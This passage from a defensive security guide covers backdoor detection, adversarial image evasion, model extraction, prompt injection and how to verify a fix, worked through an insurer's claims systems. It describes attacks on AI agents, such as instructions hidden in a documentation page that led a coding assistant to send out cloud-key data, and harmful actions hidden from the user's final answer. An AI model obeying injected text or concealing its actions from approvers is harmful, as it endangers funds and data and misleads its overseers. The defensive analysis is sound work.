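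- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detector that performed well on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals did poorly on one that changes a classifier's labels.
- *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested several ways of removing backdoors, and none fully suppressed its attack.
- *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) used a trigger that appears in the model's own earlier answers. Four defences barely reduced its success, probably because they look for oddities in the user's input.

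A clean result from one of these tools is weak evidence unless the tool was designed for the kind of backdoor in the warning. If the team knows the data was bad, it should still retrain.

### Evasion

Adversarial training means adding altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Nasr and colleagues, citing older research, say that training an image model on a fixed set of altered pictures fails quickly once attackers adapt. The method gives meaningful protection when developers calculate new alterations against the current model throughout training, but only against the kinds of alteration they use. A classifier trained to withstand faint noise may still fail when somebody prints the picture and photographs it again.

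A second check helps most if it doesn't rely on another image model. Attackers have shown they can fool a classifier and a separate detector with the same picture. The insurer could instead ask for a photograph from another angle, or compare the damage with the repair shop's invoice. Buyers will also struggle to compare products that claim to detect altered images. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that altered inputs may closely resemble the training data, and that defences against evasion and poisoning lack reliable benchmarks.

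Human review works for the claims photographs because the edits are meant to mislead a classifier, and a handler may still notice that a dent has no shadow. But a handler who sees hundreds of genuine photographs for every edited one will become less attentive. The insurer can measure this by adding a few known edited photographs to the week's claims.

### Model extraction and data leakage

The UK government tells developers who offer a model over a network interface to protect it against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting how often users can query it. It also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct the model or its training data. Its Code gives no figures for how well these measures work.

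A query limit mainly delays someone who is trying to copy a model. Suppose copying it takes 100,000 answers and each account may request 1,000 a day. One account would need 100 days, but 20 accounts would need only five. The provider should therefore apply one combined limit to all accounts that share a payment card or company, and look for accounts that send similar sets of queries.

Returning less detailed answers also makes attacks harder. The insurer's classifier could show outside users only "edited" or "not edited" and keep its numerical score internal, much as Proofpoint let customers remove spam scores from message headers. Some attacks need only the label, though. Membership inference attacks reveal whether a record was in the training data, and Nasr and colleagues count defences against them among those that researchers regularly break.

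Neither measure helps with what has already leaked. If a language model repeats customers' letters, filtering its output leaves the letters in the weights, and a differently worded question may still retrieve them. The insurer should withdraw the model and retrain it from a copy that was not trained on the letters. On the same day, it should also ask its lawyers about notification.

### Prompt injection

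OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will get past the boundary around a model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and output, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026). The largest recent test supports that assumption. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

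These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers often lack. But they had only one turn, so a patient attacker who could reply to the model might do better.

The weakest defences try to make the model recognise hostile text. Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, kept attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard test, but Nasr and colleagues raised them above 95% against both defences. Attacks also got past four filters that scan for injections, with success rates of 71% against one and over 90% against the other three. A filter is still worth having for crude attacks, as long as nobody relaxes other controls because of it.

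Limiting an AI tool's permissions can reduce the harm from an attack even when nobody recognises the attack. A Center for Internet Security report recommends giving AI tools the least access they need and requiring human approval before they run code or handle sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. These limits can fail if the settings allow too much. In one demonstration, instructions hidden in a documentation page made a coding assistant send cloud-key data to an outside address that the default settings already permitted.

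Approval has a similar weak point. To win in the competition, participants generally also had to hide the harmful action from the user by keeping any sign of it out of the model's final answer. A claims handler who reads only the assistant's summary might approve a payment to the wrong account. The approval screen should show the payee, account number and amount that the payment tool is about to use, beside the customer's bank details from the insurer's own records.

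The strongest form of separation uses different parts of the program for reading and acting. At the insurer, a model with no access to tools would read the letter and fill in a short form with the policy number, date and amount claimed. Ordinary code would check each field and pass only the form to the part that can prepare a payment. An instruction in the letter then cannot directly reach the payment tool. The attacker can still lie about the amount, but the insurer already has ways to deal with false claims from customers.

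After an attack, the team also has to find stored copies of the text, because injected instructions can persist in a database and affect later sessions even after the sender is blocked. The insurer should delete the letter from its document index and search for summaries the assistant wrote from it.

### When the supplier controls the model

The insurer can't retrain its hosted overflow model or inspect the model's training data. It can restrict what it uses the model for, switch to another version or provider, or wait for the supplier to fix the weakness.

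Restricting the model's use is usually the quickest response. The gateway could send the overflow model only internal documents, or block its access to the payment tool, within an hour. This is somewhat less convenient at busy times but doesn't require the supplier to act.

Switching models can make a large difference. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in synthetic documents and tested five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. An average can hide a serious weakness, though. GPT-4o's average was 55.8%, but attacks meant to make it falsify content, the failure an insurer would fear most in a claim summary, succeeded every time.

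A model that resists attacks may still do its job less well while under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models tested. But its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who can't steal money from the insurer might still disrupt its claims work. Before switching models, the insurer should therefore run both its attack tests and its ordinary quality tests on the new one.

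Waiting is reasonable if the supplier is changing the system and the insurer has restricted use in the meantime. After one attack used instructions in shared documents and calendar entries, Google separated two of its products. No customer could have made that change. As with EchoLeak, such a change may block one route of attack but leave the model as easy to mislead as before.

The insurer's questions to the supplier should make that difference clear:

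- Which model versions have the weakness, and which one has our account used since the first known attack?
- Did you change the model, a filter, or the program around it?
- What was the attack success rate before and after, over how many attempts, and did the testers adapt their attacks to the new version?
- Who outside your company has tested this version, and when?
- What else changed in the model's behaviour, and can we try it before the switch?
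- How long can we keep using the old version?
- For poisoning, did you train on the dataset named in the warning, and on what date did you collect it?
- Which logs can you give us to check whether anyone attacked our account?

Good suppliers can answer the question about outside testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, describes a recurring competition run by the security company Gray Swan, most recently in August, and a public bounty for attacks on complete agents. Results for complete agents are more useful to a customer than results for a model alone, but they don't cover the customer's own tools and permissions.

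The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) supports several of these questions. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and that they help customers evaluate changes through previews and numbered versions. It also announced plans to turn the Code into a standard. In January, the European standards body ETSI (2026) released EN 304 223, which builds on the same principles. A customer can cite that standard in its next contract, though a small customer may have little power to insist on it.

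### How many tests show that a fix works

Suppose a supplier says it has fixed an injection, and the insurer tries the attack 100 times without success. The true success rate could still be about 3%.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because a higher rate would produce no successes less often. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100 attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.9705, or 2.95%.

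| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. One success in 100 attempts raises the limit to about 4.7%. Even a 3% success rate is dangerous when an attacker can easily retry.

The calculation holds only for attempts like the ones in the test. A hundred small rewordings of one prompt may all fail for the same reason, so the team learns much less from them than from a hundred different attacks. A real attacker also keeps what nearly worked, changes it, and tries again, rather than choosing attempts at random.

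In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack took over the agent in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the rate rose to 81%. A limit calculated from the first set of attacks would have been correct for those attacks but would have badly understated the danger.

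CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when counting any attack that worked at least once. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would be practically certain. The 80% figure therefore suggests that some tasks almost always fail and others usually succeed, so a team should report results separately for each harmful action. The actions also differ in importance. For the insurer, one redirected payment matters more than ten letters with an altered tone.

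The scoring method can also change the result. *INFUSE* reports a success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when simple rules judged the same attack runs. A team should choose its scoring method before the first test, keep it for the second, and check the actual tool calls wherever possible.

A sound verification therefore has two parts. The team repeats the original attack at least 300 times, with varied wording, to see whether the supplier closed the reported hole. It then gives skilled testers a fixed period, perhaps three days, to break the new version in any way they can, and records the time along with the result. People should do some of this testing, because on a subset of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. If the testers fail, the team learns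 that a successful attack would take them more than three days, but it still doesn't know the true success rate.

### Closing the insurer's classifier case

The insurer's data scientists first retrain the classifier on a fixed set of altered photographs. They use older, checked images because routine retraining on customers' uploads is still on hold. The retrained classifier, version 8, misses only 1 of the original 50 photographs, and a manager suggests closing the alert. The testers then prepare 300 new photographs with version 8's training in mind, and it misses 102 of them. The alert stays open at the review on 21 December.

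For version 9, the data scientists calculate new alterations throughout training. All the figures are invented.

| Classifier | Missed, of the original 50 | Missed, of 300 tailored to that version | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 22 | 129 (43%) | 40 |
| Version 8 | 1 | 102 (34%) | 46 |
| Version 9 | 6 | 54 (18%) | 65 |

Version 9 does worse than version 8 on the original photographs but much better on the tailored ones, which are closer to what a determined fraudster would send. It also flags more genuine photographs, so more honest customers will wait for a handler.

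An 18% miss rate is too high for large payments, so the testers mix the 54 photographs the classifier missed into practice claims. Handlers recognise 36 of the photographs. Together, the classifier and the handlers miss 18 of the 300, or 6%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 9%. Product owner Maria Lund and the data scientists had agreed before the test that the top of this range must be below 10%, so the combination passes.

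Inspecting every photograph by hand would take two extra handlers. The insurer chooses to release version 9 and keep manual inspection for claims above €1,500. Handlers will also inspect any second small claim within a year from the same customer or bank account, which limits how often a fraudster can retry.

The remaining risk is mostly in the small claims. If fraudsters submitted 100 small claims with carefully altered photographs, the insurer would expect to pay about 18 of them, for a total of no more than €27,000. That is less than two salaries, but the estimate assumes that fraudsters are no more skilled than the testers. The fraud team found no altered photographs in claims since 1 September, although it could have missed skilfully altered ones.

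Lund can't accept this risk, because the losses fall outside her budget. The director of claims, whose budget pays for fraud, accepts it until 30 June 2027 in a signed note. The note records the €1,500 limit, the 18% and 6% miss rates, and how the testers obtained those rates. Any new version of the classifier, or a higher limit, needs a new test before it takes effect.

Lund then closes the alert. It reopens as soon as the insurer confirms it has paid a claim supported by a specially altered photograph. The sender would then have a method that works and would probably use it again, so the 18% estimate would no longer apply to their next claim.
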